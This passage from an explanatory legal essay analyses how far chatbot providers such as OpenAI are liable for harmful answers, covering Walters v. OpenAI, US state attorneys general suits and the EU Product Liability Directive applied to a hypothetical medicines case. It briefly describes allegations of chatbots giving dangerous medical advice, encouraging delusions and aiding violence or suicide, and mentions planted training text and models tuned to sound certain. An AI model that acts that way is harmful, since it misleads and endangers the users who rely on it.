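Warnings helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it wrongly told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked and didn't publish the claim. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because the warnings and what the journalist already knew would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the answer as fact. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, and Walters had suffered no financial loss.

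The warnings mattered in *Walters* because a defamation claim depends on how the reader understands a statement. The court did not rule that users accept the risk of false answers, and Walters was not the user and had waived nothing. In the subscriber's case, the same warnings would mainly help the provider argue that she was careless to rely on the answer. The provider's argument from the warnings would be weaker than in *Walters*, because the subscriber believed the answer and acted on it.

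A Californian named Amargo Couture alleges in a privacy suit that OpenAI disclosed her ChatGPT queries to Meta and Google. In July 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that she had consented by accepting its privacy policy (MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026)).

Consent protects a provider more when the harm is a disclosure of the user's data than when it is an injury. A waiver of negligence removes only the legal claim, and the company was still careless, whereas valid consent to a disclosure can mean that the company did nothing wrong. Whether a user consented should then depend mainly on what the privacy policy told her. A sentence about sharing data with "partners" would be poor evidence that she had agreed to let two other companies see what she typed about her health.

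### The attorneys general's suits

A state's attorney general, its chief lawyer, can sue a company for misleading consumers, and a user's agreement doesn't prevent this. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June, and a federal judge sent its case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

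The eight suits, whose claims are still unproven, mainly concern how safe OpenAI told people its products were. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, and falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. The harms they allege include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence or suicide. They also object to the age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and to its use of children's data.

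A disclaimer may be a risky defence in such a case. OpenAI can cite its terms to show that it warned people about errors. The states can answer that a parent would have seen the age rating and the reassuring public statements, but probably not a clause in terms that hardly anyone opens. If the terms conflict with those statements, they may even be evidence that the company knew more about the risks than it admitted in its advertising.

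The suits avoid some of the difficulties an individual faces. A state doesn't have to trace a wrong answer to one stage of training if it can show that a general claim about safety was misleading. But a state that wins penalties or changes to a product may not get the subscriber's hospital bill paid.

### The European Union's new rules

European Union law will soon be much clearer about who bears the loss when software injures someone. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".) Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new ones. Courts will have to decide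 whether putting a new model behind an old chatbot's name counts as such a change.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. According to its recitals, the introductory notes that explain a European law, this includes software accessed through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The Directive covers services that are free to use if they are supplied commercially. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

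An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users and any ability to keep learning after release. Warnings therefore still matter, but as one factor in whether a product is defective.

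The manufacturer can't limit or exclude this liability by contract. An "as is" clause, a "sole risk" clause or a $100 cap would have no effect on a valid claim under the Directive.

Proving a claim is also easier. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If she has established a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she can succeed by showing that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

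Manufacturers aren't liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when they released the product or while it remained under their control. This standard is objective, so a company can't rely on its own failure to test. It also can't avoid liability by arguing that a defect appeared only after release if the cause was an update, or a missing safety update, within its control.

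The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination on their own. An Odia speaker who paid more for tokens would get nothing under it, and neither would the café owner if she received a bill for copying somebody's book.

The same recitals state that information isn't a product, which is a serious obstacle for chatbot users. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion under the old rules in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

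The better view is that the chatbot's answer about the two medicines differed in kind from the newspaper's text, though a provider would argue otherwise. Somebody had written the newspaper's fixed text, while the chatbot produced its answer by running, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution". But the Directive doesn't mention chatbots' answers, and no court has yet applied it to one.

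Member states also have to write the Directive into their own law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. The table covers 22 of the 27 member states. It combines Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and eastern Europe as of late November, with a wider survey from September by Baird (2026).

| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia |
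| Draft published, but no law by late November | Austria, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Poland, Romania |
| Draft prepared by September | Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Slovenia, Sweden |
| No published draft by September | Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia |

Germany and the Netherlands had bills in parliament in September and aimed to adopt them in the autumn. Delays matter because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until her country implements the Directive, she has to rely on existing national law, which judges should interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft would apply to products released from 9 December even if parliament passed it later.

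### The medicines case under the Directive

Suppose the subscriber lives in Croatia and used a chatbot released there in January 2027. The Directive covers losses like her hospital bill and lost wages. If the court accepted that the chatbot's answer could make it a defective product, she wouldn't have to say which stage went wrong, because the test concerns the safety of the finished product. The stages would still affect the evidence and the provider's defences.

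If the cause lay in data collection, she could ask for the provider's test results in Burmese and its records of what the filters removed. The provider could hardly call a shortage of Burmese medical text undiscoverable if an ordinary test would have exposed it. Well-hidden planted text might qualify as undiscoverable, but the provider would have to prove that no available method could have found its effects.

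She would find it harder to blame tokenization, since nobody has established how much splitting a drug's name into fragments affects an answer about it. The rule on technical complexity could help her, but she would still have to show that the tokenizer was a likely cause. The provider would be liable for the whole product even if it had taken the tokenizer from another company. That company might also be liable if the tokenizer itself was defective.

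The provider couldn't claim that pretraining errors were an unknown danger, because researchers have described them for years. It would argue instead that people aren't entitled to expect a chatbot to be right every time. That is surely true for a question about someone's birthday, but a provider that accepts health questions in Burmese gives users reason to expect some protection from dangerous answers. A court could find the product defective because it guessed when it should have declined to answer.

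Fine-tuning would also matter, because a provider that had trained the model to sound certain would have trouble relying on a general warning elsewhere on the screen.

The provider's position would be weakest if the fault arose in deployment. Suppose it released a sound model in January and introduced a bug in March that dropped the most probable token. The safety of the January version wouldn't free the provider from liability, because the software was still under its control. A prompt and honest explanation in April wouldn't remove an injured user's claim either. She would normally have three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. She might first learn of the defect from the provider's explanation.

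Her own conduct could still reduce the award. If the chatbot had clearly told her to ask a pharmacist before taking both medicines, and she had ignored it, a court might find her a quarter at fault and award €6,000 of an €8,000 loss. If she had given the pills to her father instead, he could bring his own claim even without an account, and the company couldn't reduce what it owed him by blaming her for passing on its answer.
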